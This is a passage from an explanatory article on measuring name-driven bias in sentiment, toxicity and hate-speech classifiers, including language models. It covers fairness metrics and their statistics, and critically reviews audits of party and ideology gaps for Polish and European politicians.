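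These words also signal nationality. A later study that Das and colleagues cite links *jol* with India and *pani* with Bangladesh. Over 91% of people in Bangladesh are Muslim, so religion and nationality are hard to separate, and a Bangladeshi Hindu may not fit either pattern. Das and colleagues labeled these pairs by nationality. To isolate religion, an auditor could compare a Hindu and a Muslim name in the same sentence, once with *jol* and once with *pani*. A gap between the names in both versions could not come from the word for water. The set leaves out Bengali Buddhists and Christians, about 1% of the population, so an audit meant to protect them needs its own names and words.

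## Measuring how far predictions shift

Scoring every sentence with every name produces a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each name. An auditor has to reduce that table to a few numbers, and the choice of numbers limits what the audit can find. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and tested 15 of the metrics they found. Only two of the 15 had a sign that shows which group is treated better. With any of the other 13, an auditor could learn that a classifier treats two parties differently but not which party it favours.

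In the formulas below, f(x, n) is the classifier's score for sentence x with name n in the slot. If the classifier gives only labels, 1 can stand for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative.

### Shifts, spreads and flips

The **average score shift** of a name is the mean difference between the score with that name and the score of the original sentence:

shift(n) = mean over sentences of [f(x, n) − f(x, original)]

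Prabhakaran and colleagues defined this measure, using the version of the sentence with a pronoun as the original. A shift of 0.03 in a toxicity model means that the name adds 0.03 to the score on average. The measure shows whether a particular person's name raises or lowers the score, but shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Averaging the absolute differences reveals these shifts.

**Spread** and **range** describe a whole list of names. For each sentence, the auditor computes the standard deviation of the scores across names, or the highest score minus the lowest, and then averages over sentences:

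spread = mean over sentences of [standard deviation over names of f(x, n)]

range = mean over sentences of [highest f(x, n) − lowest f(x, n)]

For the four singers in the earlier example, the range is 0.21 and the spread is about 0.08. The range depends only on the two most extreme names, so it can only stay the same or grow as names are added. An audit with 1,319 names will usually find a larger range than an audit of the same classifier with 20. The spread doesn't grow in this way, but neither measure shows which names get the high scores.

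The **flip rate** is the share of sentence and name combinations whose label differs from the label of the original sentence. Prabhakaran and colleagues use a related measure, the Jaccard distance. Let O be the set of sentences that the classifier flags in their original form, and N the set that it flags with a given name:

label distance = 1 − (number of sentences in both O and N) ÷ (number in O or N or both)

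Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 1,000 comments when they contain the pronoun and 50 when the name replaces it, and 40 comments are in both sets. The sets contain 60 different comments in total, so the distance is 1 − 40/60, or 0.33. Only 20 of the 1,000 comments changed label, a flip rate of 2%. The distance suits a moderator who sees only flagged comments, while the flip rate suits a researcher who counts labels over the whole collection. The distance can also be large because the classifier flags few comments. This probably partly explains why Prabhakaran and colleagues found high distances at high thresholds, even though names tended to change the scores of high-scoring sentences less.

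Both label measures miss any shift that stays on one side of the threshold, such as a change in score from 0.10 to 0.45 when the threshold is 0.5. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend reporting at least one measure based on scores and one based on labels.

For community terms, Garg and colleagues defined the **counterfactual token fairness gap**. The auditor swaps the term in a sentence x for other terms on a list, which gives new versions x′, and averages the absolute differences:

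gap(x) = mean over versions x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|

The earlier pair of sentences about gay and straight people has a gap of 0.96. The gap for a whole dataset is the mean over its sentences. Taking the absolute value stops opposite differences from cancelling, but also hides which community scored higher. A gap of 0.1 can mean that one community always scores 0.1 higher, or that each community scores higher in half of the sentences. Garg and colleagues computed the gap only on texts of at most ten words or word pieces, because swaps make sense more often in short texts. Their measurements are therefore little evidence about long posts.

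All of these measures change the name and keep the rest of the sentence. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) also keeps the word and changes the rest. It defines a word's necessity as the chance that a hateful label changes when the word changes, and its sufficiency as the chance that the label stays hateful when the word stays and other words change. In "I hate women", a good hate speech classifier should give "women" fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should give the word low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is harmless. High sufficiency for "Muslims" would mean that the classifier reacts to the word almost regardless of the words around it. The estimates depend on the language model that writes the replacement words, so someone should read a sample of its sentences.

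### Inconsistency and partisan bias

Elbouanani and colleagues measure **inconsistency** with entropy, a quantity from information theory that is zero when all outcomes are the same and largest when they are evenly divided. For each sentence, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of names that receive the labels positive, neutral and negative:

H(x) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

A label that no name receives adds nothing to H(x). The inconsistency score is the mean of H(x) over all sentences. With base-2 logarithms, H(x) is in bits. A sentence that gets the same label with every name has an entropy of 0, an even split between two labels gives 1, and an even split among three gives about 1.58. With natural logarithms, the two-way split gives 0.69 instead of 1, so figures from different audits are comparable only if they use the same base. Entropy also does not depend on the order of the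 labels, so a split between positive and negative counts the same as a split between positive and neutral, although the first is a worse error.

The **directional gap** between parties A and B uses each name's average score over all sentences:

gap = (mean of the averages of party A's names) − (mean of the averages of party B's names)

An invented example shows how entropy and the gap differ. Two classifiers, P and Q, label two sentences, each filled in turn with six names, three from each party. A positive label counts as 1 and a neutral label as 0.

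| Classifier and sentence | Party A's names | Party B's names | Entropy | Gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, sentence 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 1 |
| P, sentence 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Q, sentence 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 1/3 |
| Q, sentence 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 bit | −1/3 |

Every row has three positive names out of six, so its entropy is 1 bit for both classifiers. The other unsigned measures don't separate them either. Both classifiers have a range of 1, a spread of 0.5, and an average absolute difference of 0.6 between each name and the other five. But the party gap, averaged over the sentences, is 1 for P, the largest possible with these labels, and 0 for Q. A newspaper that used P to compare coverage of the parties would publish a false result in favour of A. Q is just as unreliable on any one sentence, but its errors cancel in the party totals.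 An auditor therefore can't infer partisan bias from a high inconsistency score without also checking the direction of the shifts.

A classifier with an overall gap of zero can still be biased on individual topics. If sentence 1 stands for hundreds of sentences about immigration and sentence 2 for hundreds about taxes, Q favours party A by a third of a point on immigration and party B by the same amount on taxes. A researcher who studied only one of these topics would get a biased answer, so an auditor should report the gap by topic as well as overall. The auditor should also report the average for each name, because a single politician can produce a party gap when the test uses few names.

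A classifier that labels every sentence neutral is useless, but it shows no shifts, flips, inconsistency or gap. To detect this problem, the auditor needs to know which labels are correct.

### Measures that need true labels

With true labels, an auditor can also use ordinary posts that nobody has edited, and compare how often the classifier is wrong about posts that mention different communities. For a community term t:

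false positive rate(t) = harmless posts naming t that the classifier flags ÷ all harmless posts naming t

false negative rate(t) = hostile posts naming t that the classifier misses ÷ all hostile posts naming t

A high false positive rate silences people who talk about the community, and a high false negative rate leaves abuse of the community online. A single accuracy figure would combine the two kinds of error.

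Suppose a hostility classifier flags 30 of 200 harmless posts that name one faith and 12 of 200 that name another. The false positive rates are 15% and 6%, a gap of 9 percentage points. Another sample of posts would give a somewhat different gap, and the standard error estimates how much such results typically vary. For two separate samples it is

√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200) = 0.030

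or 3.0 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, so it runs from about 3 to 15 points. The classifier very probably flags harmless posts about the first faith more often, but the sample is too small to say whether the problem is slight or severe. The ratio of the rates, 2.5, sounds more precise than it is. Rates of 0.5% and 0.2% have the same ratio, and for this reason Czarnowska and colleagues warn against reporting ratios without the rates themselves.

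The gap may have a cause other than the name of the faith. Posts about the first faith may more often quote insults or discuss violence, and the classifier may react to those words. The auditor can check by putting both names into the same 200 harmless posts. Suppose the classifier flags 10 posts with either name, 20 only with the first faith and 2 only with the second. The totals are again 30 and 12 and the gap is still 9 points, but the rest of the text can no longer explain it. The interval narrows to about 4.6 to 13.4 points because each post is compared with itself, and the standard error is calculated from the 200 differences, one for each post. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired comparisons wherever two sets of results share the same questions.

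Tests on swapped posts and tests on unedited posts can disagree about whether a classifier is biased. Garg and colleagues describe a classifier that is right about every unedited post that mentions each community, but wrong when a swap puts a community in a context where it never appeared in the data. Conversely, a classifier can ignore names altogether and still make more mistakes about one community, because it does badly on the subjects people discuss in connection with that community. Both problems harm the people whose posts are removed, but they need different remedies, so a thorough audit includes both tests.

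When there are many communities, researchers often combine the rates into one number. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, gives the formula for a common one, the false positive equality difference, which sums the distances between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. In the example with two faiths, each faith's rate is 4.5 points from the overall rate of 10.5%, so the sum is 9 points. With ten faiths at the same distance, the sum would be 45 points, although no faith is treated worse than before. Dividing by the number of terms, as Czarnowska and colleagues propose, gives 4.5 in both cases. This average can still be low when one community is treated badly and many others are treated well, so the report should also include the separate rates.

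A signed measure can also mislead. *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an audit by the consultancy PwC, takes the hate score of a sentence about one community and subtracts the mean score of its versions about other communities. It reverses the sign for harmless sentences and adds up the results, so a positive total means the classifier favours the first community. But suppose the classifier adds 0.1 to the score of every sentence about Muslims. Each harmless sentence contributes −0.1 and each hateful one +0.1, so a test set with equal numbers of both gives a total of zero. The classifier would catch more abuse of Muslims but also wrongly flag more harmless sentences about them, and the measure would show no difference. Separate totals for harmless and hateful sentences avoid this.

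Error rates also depend on the threshold, which differs from site to site. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore use measures that need no threshold. They start from the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmless post scores lower than a randomly chosen hostile one. A value of 1 means that the classifier ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. They compute it in three ways for each community:

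- **Subgroup AUC** uses harmless and hostile posts that all mention the community. A low value means that the classifier can't tell abuse of the community from ordinary talk about it.
- **BPSN AUC** ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless posts that mention the community with hostile posts that don't. A low value points to false positives.
- **BNSP AUC** ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares hostile posts that mention the community with harmless posts that don't. A low value points to false negatives.

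Suppose that two harmless posts about a faith score 0.55 and 0.65, two hostile posts about it score 0.85 and 0.95, and two hostile posts about other things score 0.60 and 0.90. The subgroup AUC is 1, since both harmless posts about the faith score below both hostile ones. The BPSN AUC is 0.75, because in one of the four pairs the harmless post about the faith, at 0.65, scores above the hostile post about something else, at 0.60. Any threshold low enough to flag that hostile post would also flag the harmless one.

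An AUC of 1 shows that some threshold would separate the posts, not that the site uses it. In a simulation by Borkan and colleagues, a classifier gave slightly higher scores to all posts about one community. All three AUCs were at least 0.99, yet a site with a badly placed threshold could still flag far more harmless posts about that community. To detect such shifts, they add the average equality gap, which compares posts with the same true label:

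average equality gap = ½ − (chance that a post not mentioning the community scores higher than one that does)

The equality gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and was 0.42 in that simulation, for harmless and hostile posts alike. It measures how often posts about the community score higher than other posts, not by how much. If every harmless post about the community scored 0.11 and every other harmless post 0.10, the gap would reach its maximum of 0.5, although only a threshold between those two scores would treat the groups differently. In a simulation where the community's scores were more widely scattered around the same average, neither the AUCs nor the equality gaps changed noticeably.

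Mistakes made by the people who labelled the posts affect all measures in this group. If annotators more readily label criticism of one faith as hostile than criticism of another, a classifier that copies them will still have low error rates.

### Separating shifts from noise

Even with perfect labels, part of a measured shift can be due to chance, particularly when a prompted language model's answers are partly random. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for analysing tests of language models, points out that when a model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

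Unsigned measures are especially vulnerable to noise, because it can only push them away from zero. Imagine a prompted model that answers "positive" 90% of the time and "neutral" 10% of the time, whatever name the sentence contains. Over a long list of names, the entropy of its answers would be about 0.47 bits, which an auditor could easily mistake for sensitivity to names. The right comparison is a null test, such as the one in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The equivalent for a name audit is to run one name as many times as there are names on the list, treat the runs as different names, and compute every measure. Only the amount by which the results for the real names exceed these can count as name sensitivity.

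Repeated runs also reduce the noise. Averaging K runs per sentence divides the variance from random answers by K but leaves the variance from differences between sentences unchanged. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two runs reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. When the model answers without written reasoning and its label probabilities are available, using them directly gives the full reduction from a single run.

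Setting the temperature to zero hides most of the random variation without improving the measurement. A label that the model would have chosen 51% of the time then appears every time, and a name that lowers this to 49% flips it. In one of Miller's examples, rounding probabilities in this way triples the variance between questions. Miller advises against changing the temperature unless the lower setting is the one under study, so an auditor should use the temperature the classifier runs at in practice. Answers can also differ between runs at temperature zero. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites tests at this setting in which technical differences between runs made accuracy vary by a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

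*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that repeating a prompt can't show how the results depend on its wording, because the wording is the same in every run. Measuring that dependence requires several versions of the instructions, and the paper finds that three are too few for a precise estimate. How much the wording matters varies by task. When Messing had three language models judge the safety of 141 chatbot answers, the choice of model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the overall effect of prompt wording for less than 0.5%, though another 12.4% came from the same rewording affecting models differently. Using three prompts and three models instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions with the same three models cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.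 These proportions may not hold for political sentiment, so a large audit should start with a small trial.

Noise also inflates the differences between communities in unedited posts. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that the measured variance of a rate across groups is too high, on average, by the mean of the groups' squared standard errors. If a classifier is exactly 80% accurate for each of 100 communities and is tested on 50 posts from each, every measured accuracy has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50 = 0.0032. The measured accuracies will therefore have a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points, even though the true accuracies are identical. Subtracting the mean squared standard error from the measured variance corrects the estimate.

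The bootstrap, the usual way to get a confidence interval, fails here. It redraws the posts at random many times, with repetition, to see how much the answer varies, but each redraw adds a second layer of sampling noise. In 1,000 simulations by Lum and colleagues with 100 equally accurate groups of the same size, the ordinary 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero. Applying the simple correction to each redraw did not help, but a version that subtracts both layers of noise contained the true value 99.7% of the time.

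### Few politicians, many sentences

So far the noise has come from sentences, posts and random answers. When the question is whether a classifier favours one party, the choice of politicians matters too, and it usually matters most. One way to keep these sources apart is a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a score. For sentence i and politician j:

score(i, j) = overall mean + sentence effect(i) + β × party(j) + name effect(j) + remainder(i, j)

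Here party(j) is 1 for party A and 0 for party B. The sentence effect accounts for some sentences being positive whoever they are about. The coefficient β is the party gap, and the name effect captures differences between politicians in the same party. If every name appears in every sentence, β equals the simple directional gap. The regression is more useful when some predictions are missing, for example because the model refused to answer, or when the auditor adds gender, office or fame. It still can't separate the effect of party from that of office in a case like the Polish audit.

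Leaving out the name effect is a serious mistake, because the program then treats every prediction as independent evidence about the party, even though thousands of predictions about the same politician share whatever is peculiar to that politician. Miller describes the general problem using tests that ask several questions about each text. If the answers about one text agree perfectly, they count as only one observation. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

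The size of the mistake is easy to calculate. Suppose politicians within a party differ from each other with a standard deviation of 0.10 in their average score, and single predictions vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.30, after removing the sentence effects. With k politicians per party and m sentences, the squared standard error of the party gap is

2 × 0.10² ÷ k + 2 × 0.30² ÷ (k × m)

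More sentences shrink only the second term.

| Politicians per party | Sentences | Standard error if every prediction counts as independent | Standard error with name effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.021 |

Testing a hundred times as many sentences barely improves the estimate, while testing ten times as many politicians cuts the standard error by two thirds. The naive calculation, which ignores the choice of politicians, gets worse as the audit grows. With five politicians per party and 10,000 sentences, a gap of 0.05 that came purely from which politicians were chosen would appear to be 25 standard errors from zero. Messing found the same pattern in simulations of language model tests, where intervals that ignored the choice of prompt and model contained the true value less often as the number of test items rose.

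A narrow interval is justified in one case, when the six names are the only candidates in an election and the classifier will only ever be used on them. The politicians are then not a sample from a larger group, and the name effects are part of the result. However, the conclusion applies only to those six candidates, not to their parties in general.

A permutation test shows the same thing without a formula. The auditor computes the party gap, then reassigns the party labels among the politicians in every possible way and recomputes the gap each time. The p-value is the share of assignments with a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Six politicians can be assigned to two parties of three in only 20 ways. For classifier P in the worked example, only the true assignment and its mirror image give a gap as large as the real one, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three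 politicians per party, even a perfect separation of the parties therefore misses the usual 0.05 threshold, however many sentences the auditor uses. The lowest possible p-value is 0.03 (2/70) with four politicians per party and 0.008 (2/252) with five.

A permutation test must shuffle party labels between politicians, so that all predictions about one politician keep the same label. An auditor who shuffles labels between single predictions will get a tiny p-value for almost any list of names. If the names come in matched pairs, such as two prime ministers from different parties, the auditor should swap labels only within each pair, and will then need at least six pairs to reach a p-value of 0.05.

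Czarnowska and colleagues instead averaged the scores for all of a group's terms within each template before testing, so their sample was 60 templates. This method can test whether a difference would also appear with other sentences, but not whether it would appear with other names, which we would need to know to make a claim about a party.

Their results also show why a p-value can't be used to measure the size of a gap. Nationality affected their sentiment models less than any other attribute they tested, yet in one model the p-value for nationality was about 10⁻¹⁴. With enough consistent data, a significance test will detect a difference too small to matter.

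Running many tests creates the opposite danger, false alarms. If an audit compares 20 community terms with the rest and uses a limit of 0.05 each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when the tests are independent and the classifier treats all the terms alike. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here, but it is so strict that with hundreds of terms it will miss real gaps. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to at most 5%, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. The auditor should also name the main comparison before seeing any results, since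 no correction can account for unreported tests.

Elbouanani and colleagues compared every pair of eight political alignments in both directions, for seven models in six languages. That makes 2,352 tests, of which about 24 would be significant by chance alone at their threshold of 0.01. Their main pattern, in which the left and centre do better than the right and far right, recurs far too often for chance to explain it. A single significant result for one pair of alignments, in one model and one language, is much weaker evidence. The p-values for GPT-4o-mini in English and Chinese are identical in every cell of their tables, which looks like a copying error, so they should count as evidence about only one language.

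## What happens when a politician's name is swapped

Swapping a politician's name in a text changed the output of both classifiers in a 2019 test, and of all seven language models in the largest later test. It is much harder to tell whether these changes favour one side of politics.

### Early results from online comments

Prabhakaran and colleagues ran their pronoun replacements through two English models, one for toxicity and one for sentiment. In comments on politicians' Facebook posts, the highest and lowest scores for the same comment differed by an average of 0.107 for toxicity and 0.360 for sentiment. The sentiment scale runs from −1 to 1 and is twice as wide as the toxicity scale, so these differences equal 11% of the toxicity scale and 18% of the sentiment scale.

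The ranges on the fitness forum (0.103 and 0.364) were almost the same as those for political comments, and the largest came from comments on the posts of other public figures (0.118 and 0.420).

The toxicity labels changed too. Of the comments flagged as toxic in at least one version, roughly 10 to 40% were flagged in only one, depending on the threshold (a label distance of 0.10 to 0.40).

These results can't show a party bias because the list mixed politicians with actors, musicians and athletes, and Prabhakaran and colleagues published the professions but hid the names. In Reddit comments, politicians' and actors' names tended to raise the toxicity score more than musicians' and athletes' names did. The same name can also affect models differently. When four singers' names were put into "I hate X", the sentence with Justin Timberlake got the highest toxicity score, but the one with Rihanna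 got the most negative sentiment score (−0.60, against −0.30 for Timberlake).

Language models can associate a first name alone with a politician. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) found in *You are grounded!* that GPT-2 XL continued the single word "Donald" with "Trump" with a probability of 71%. The probability was still 34% after a sentence that introduced Donald as the speaker's best friend. They also swapped the names of two people in short texts and tested whether question-answering models changed their answers. In one model, swaps involving the name Hillary changed the answer 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the average name. When they trained the same base model on a different set of questions, the figures fell to 5% for Hillary and 2.5% for the average name. The strength of a name's effect therefore depends heavily on the examples used to train a model for its task.

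### A Polish model and the governing coalition

To compare parties, an auditor needs politicians whose parties are known, preferably all from one country. Plisiecki and colleagues had such a list, as well as a model they had built for another project to score the emotional tone of Polish political posts from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). Twenty psychology students had labelled 10,000 posts, with five rating each post. On posts held back for testing, the model's scores correlated at 0.87 with the students' ratings, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given no cause for concern.

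They scored the names of 24 politicians in three settings. On their own, the names scored between 42.3 and 56.6, with a standard deviation of 3.17. In neutral sentences, the average score was 54.4 and the standard deviation was 4.35. In sentences with political wording, the average was 45.7 and the standard deviation was only 1.29, probably because the model also relied on words such as "support" and "against".

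A regression then estimated how much of the variation was associated with party and gender. It gave more weight to politicians mentioned more often in the training posts and excluded two who were never mentioned, leaving 22. The first row of the table shows the estimated score of a man from United Right, the governing coalition at the time. Each of the other rows shows the points to add for another group, with standard errors in brackets.

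| Group | Name alone | Neutral sentences | Political sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Right (right, governing) | 45.40 | 48.61 | 43.89 |
| Third Way (centre-right) | +5.73 (2.37) | +9.09 (3.26) | +2.72 (0.93) |
| Confederation (right to far right) | +6.15 (3.10) | +8.37 (4.28) | +2.56 (1.22) |
| Civic Coalition (centre) | +5.83 (1.31) | +3.71 (1.80) | +2.30 (0.51) |
| New Left (left) | +3.03 (2.56) | +5.46 (3.53) | +2.51 (1.01) |
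| Women, compared with men | +9.77 (3.48) | +10.10 (4.80) | +1.88 (1.37) |

The governing coalition scored lowest in every setting, but scores did not follow the parties' left-right order. Confederation, the group furthest to the right, scored higher than New Left in all three columns. Most individual estimates are imprecise. Civic Coalition has the clearest gap for names alone, at more than four standard errors from zero, but its gap in neutral sentences is only about two standard errors from zero.

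Plisiecki and colleagues estimate that a politician's name can move the score of a single text by up to 6 points, or half a standard deviation. They report much larger standardised differences between groups of politicians, 1.55 for names alone and 1.87 for political sentences. These figures divide the gap between groups by the variation among politicians, which is small, so they measure how consistently the groups differ rather than how large the gap is. The 1.87 corresponds to a gap of 2.3 points out of 100.

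### How much 22 politicians can prove

Party and gender together explained about 66% of the variance for names alone, 52% in neutral sentences and 66% in political ones. These percentages are inflated because the regression estimates five differences from only 22 politicians. Even with random scores, it would explain about 24% of the variance on average (5 ÷ 21). The adjusted figures, which correct for this, are still substantial at 55%, 37% and 56%.

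Plisiecki and colleagues also ran permutation tests, shuffling the scores among the politicians 100,000 times. The p-values were 0.008 for names alone, 0.049 for neutral sentences and 0.018 for political sentences. Each test was of a regression that included both party and gender, so a low p-value does not show that party alone matters. For names alone, they also ran the regression with party as the only predictor, and the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

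Adding gender to the regression lowers the p-value from 0.051 to 0.008, but the list has only two women. In practice, the adjustment sets aside two scores that were high for their parties. Including gender is reasonable, since a gender effect could otherwise hide a party effect. But Plisiecki and colleagues chose this version because it fitted best among several they compared, and two people are a weak basis for that choice. When they also added public trust in each politician, or the average rating of the posts that mentioned each one, the p-value stayed between 0.017 and 0.039.

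The weighting makes the effective sample even smaller. Jarosław Kaczyński, leader of the main governing party, appears in 71 of the 459 posts that mention anyone on the list, so he carries about 15% of the total weight. His coalition is also the regression's baseline for all the others.

My reading of all this would be too generous if it stopped at "significant", and too harsh if it dismissed the audit.

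The model probably scored the governing coalition's politicians lower, but the evidence for a gap with any single opposition party is weak, except for Civic Coalition.

Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the gap arose because the students let their political views affect their ratings and the model learned this from them. They argue that differences in the posts themselves were not the cause, partly because the average rating of the posts about a politician did not explain the model's scores. But the students supplied those ratings, so if they had marked down posts about the governing coalition, the averages should reflect that too. The result therefore either counts against both explanations or shows only that averages over a median of 8.5 posts are noisy. Retraining the model without the posts about politicians weakened the party pattern, but this removed the posts and their ratings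 together, so it can't show which of them caused the pattern.

According to the preprint of the audit, Plisiecki and colleagues sent the 20 students a questionnaire with two questions on political issues five months after the labelling, but nobody asked which party they supported. Fifteen students replied. All 15 agreed that gay and lesbian people should be free to live as they wish. On reducing income differences, five agreed, five disagreed and five were neutral. If socially progressive views had driven the ratings, New Left should have scored well above Confederation, and it did not. In the preprint, Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that dislike of the government may have mattered more than ideology. In the journal version, from February 2025, they move the questionnaire to an appendix and call its evidence tentative, which seems right.

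A later experiment shows that a test on 22 politicians can rule out very little. Plisiecki (2026), in *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction*, repeated the regressions on a new model that receives the emotional value of each word and the structure of the sentence, but not the words themselves. No party difference was significant. For names alone, however, the estimated advantage of Civic Coalition was 0.93 points with a standard error of 3.66, so the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 9 and easily includes the original gap of 5.83. Plisiecki therefore calls this test inconclusive.

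### Left and right across 1,319 politicians

Elbouanani and colleagues avoided the problem of a short list by inserting the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. They had seven language models label the sentiment toward the politician in each sentence. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Aya-Expanse-32B, Mistral-7B, and two sizes each of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen (7 and 72 billion). They ran the test in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, which produced nearly 25 million labels.

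The sentences are evenly divided among the three labels, so with positive counted as 1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1, a perfect classifier would average zero for every politician. The average was −0.23 for Donald Trump and −0.28 for Marine Le Pen, but +0.13 for John F. Kennedy and +0.12 for Jacinda Ardern. A classifier would average −0.23 if it labelled 23 of every 100 sentences one step too low, for example negative instead of neutral, and the rest correctly. Averages for invented names stayed between about −0.06 and +0.04, so a famous name can shift predictions several times as much as an unknown one.

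On average across the models, the left, centre-left and centre had an advantage over the right and far right in all six languages, but individual models differed. In English, Llama 3-70B favoured the left, centre-left and centre. It rated the far left significantly below all three and about level with the centre-right, and it rated the far right lowest. GPT-4o-mini treated the far left no worse than the left in any language. It never rated the far right significantly below the right, and in Arabic it rated the right below the far right.

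Adolf Hitler (who averaged −0.81), Heinrich Himmler (−0.55) and Joseph Stalin (−0.34) hardly belong in a test of ordinary political bias, but they do not explain the overall pattern. If the far right makes up about an eighth of the list, Hitler lowers the far-right average by only about 0.005. The statistical tests also compare ranks, so one extreme score has little influence on them.

A more serious concern is the prompt, which contained nine worked examples, three for each label. One negative example was a sentence about Le Pen, which says that two run-off candidates would try to win over protest voters, including the many who had backed her ideas. It contains little explicit criticism of her, and a reader could reasonably call it neutral. The other two negative examples were about Angela Merkel, a centre-right politician who also appears in a positive example. No left-wing politician appears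 in a negative one. A model could learn from these examples to treat a mention of a far-right politician as negative. Elbouanani and colleagues got similar patterns when they replaced the word labels with numbers or restricted the possible answers, but neither change rules out this explanation. Swapping the politicians in the examples would test it directly.

The surplus of men on the far right probably explains very little. Among the invented names, women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, a difference that would lower the far right's average by only about 0.006.

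Nationality is harder to separate from political alignment. The tests pool politicians from many countries, and Russian names are overrepresented on the far left. Since the models also tended to rate invented Russian names low, part of the far left's lower score may be due to nationality rather than politics. Elbouanani and colleagues also compared politicians' labels sentence by sentence and found two broad groups, which they describe as figures from liberal democracies and figures with possible authoritarian tendencies. Some politicians from different countries but the same political side received similar labels, such as the socialists Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz, with a similarity of 0.92. But all politicians appeared in the same sentences, which makes their labels similar to begin with, so a high similarity is hard to interpret without knowing what is typical for two unrelated politicians.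 Comparing left and right within each country would be a cleaner test of party bias.

The sentences also limit how far the result generalizes, because they come from European journalism, much of it about the euro crisis and the politics of those years. Names could affect a language model's predictions differently in tweets, where the wording is more openly hostile and often sarcastic.

### Language and model size

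The gaps between political alignments were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. In at least three of the 42 combinations of model and language (Mistral-7B in Chinese and in Arabic, and Qwen-7B in Arabic), no two alignments differed significantly. Smaller gaps do not necessarily make a classifier safer. Some may arise because a model is worse at understanding the sentences or recognising the names, so its labels depend less on either. With the chosen prompt and the original names, Mistral-7B had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.69 in English and 0.53 in Arabic.

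Aya-Expanse-32B, the only one of the seven models trained specifically for multilingual work, had clear gaps in Arabic, Russian and Chinese too. Elbouanani and colleagues point out that much of its training text was translated from languages such as English, which may have carried the associations over. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because only one such model was tested.

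Of these findings, the effect of model size would matter most for newer models. Llama 3-70B and Qwen-72B had larger gaps than their smaller versions. Qwen-72B's labels were also more consistent across languages than Qwen-7B's. In Arabic, Llama 3-70B had a significant bias against the far right, but Llama 3-8B did not. A likely reason is that a larger model stores more information about each politician, including the tone in which people write about them.

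However, the evidence comes from two pairs of models, each pair from a single family. *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary from CEA-List, the French laboratory where the research took place, suggests that the most powerful models amplify trends in their training data. Two pairs are too few to support such a general rule. Developers also change the training text and fine-tuning from one generation to the next, and either change could strengthen or weaken the effect of a name, whatever the model's size.

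### Hiding or exchanging the target

A researcher can also hide the original name, rather than try many others, and check whether the label changes. *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?* (Maab, Hassan and Haider, 2026) takes this approach with 3,700 sentences from US news, already labelled for bias and political leaning. GPT-4o rewrote each sentence by replacing a target with a pronoun, a vague term such as "the movement", or an opposing target, such as Republicans for Democrats. Small Llama and Qwen models then judged whether each version was biased and whether it leaned left, centre or right.

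Replacing the target with a pronoun or a vague term changed Qwen-14B's bias label in 4.4% of sentences and its political leaning label in 24.7%. Maab and colleagues conclude that the model labels bias mainly from explicit wording but relies on the target to label leaning.

The first half of that conclusion does not follow. Qwen-14B correctly labeled 99% of the biased sentences, but only 53% of the sentences it labeled biased really were. Given the mix of labels in the data, it must have labeled about 92% of all the original sentences biased. A model that gives nearly every sentence the same label is likely to change few labels when a name is swapped, so the low figure is weak evidence of sound judgment.

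The figure for political leaning is more informative but still hard to interpret. The model got the leaning right in only 48% of the original sentences, compared with about 33% for random guessing, and labels that uncertain may change for reasons unrelated to the target. Running the unchanged sentences twice would show how many labels change anyway. The target is also legitimate evidence of political leaning, so a different label after the target is removed may be reasonable.

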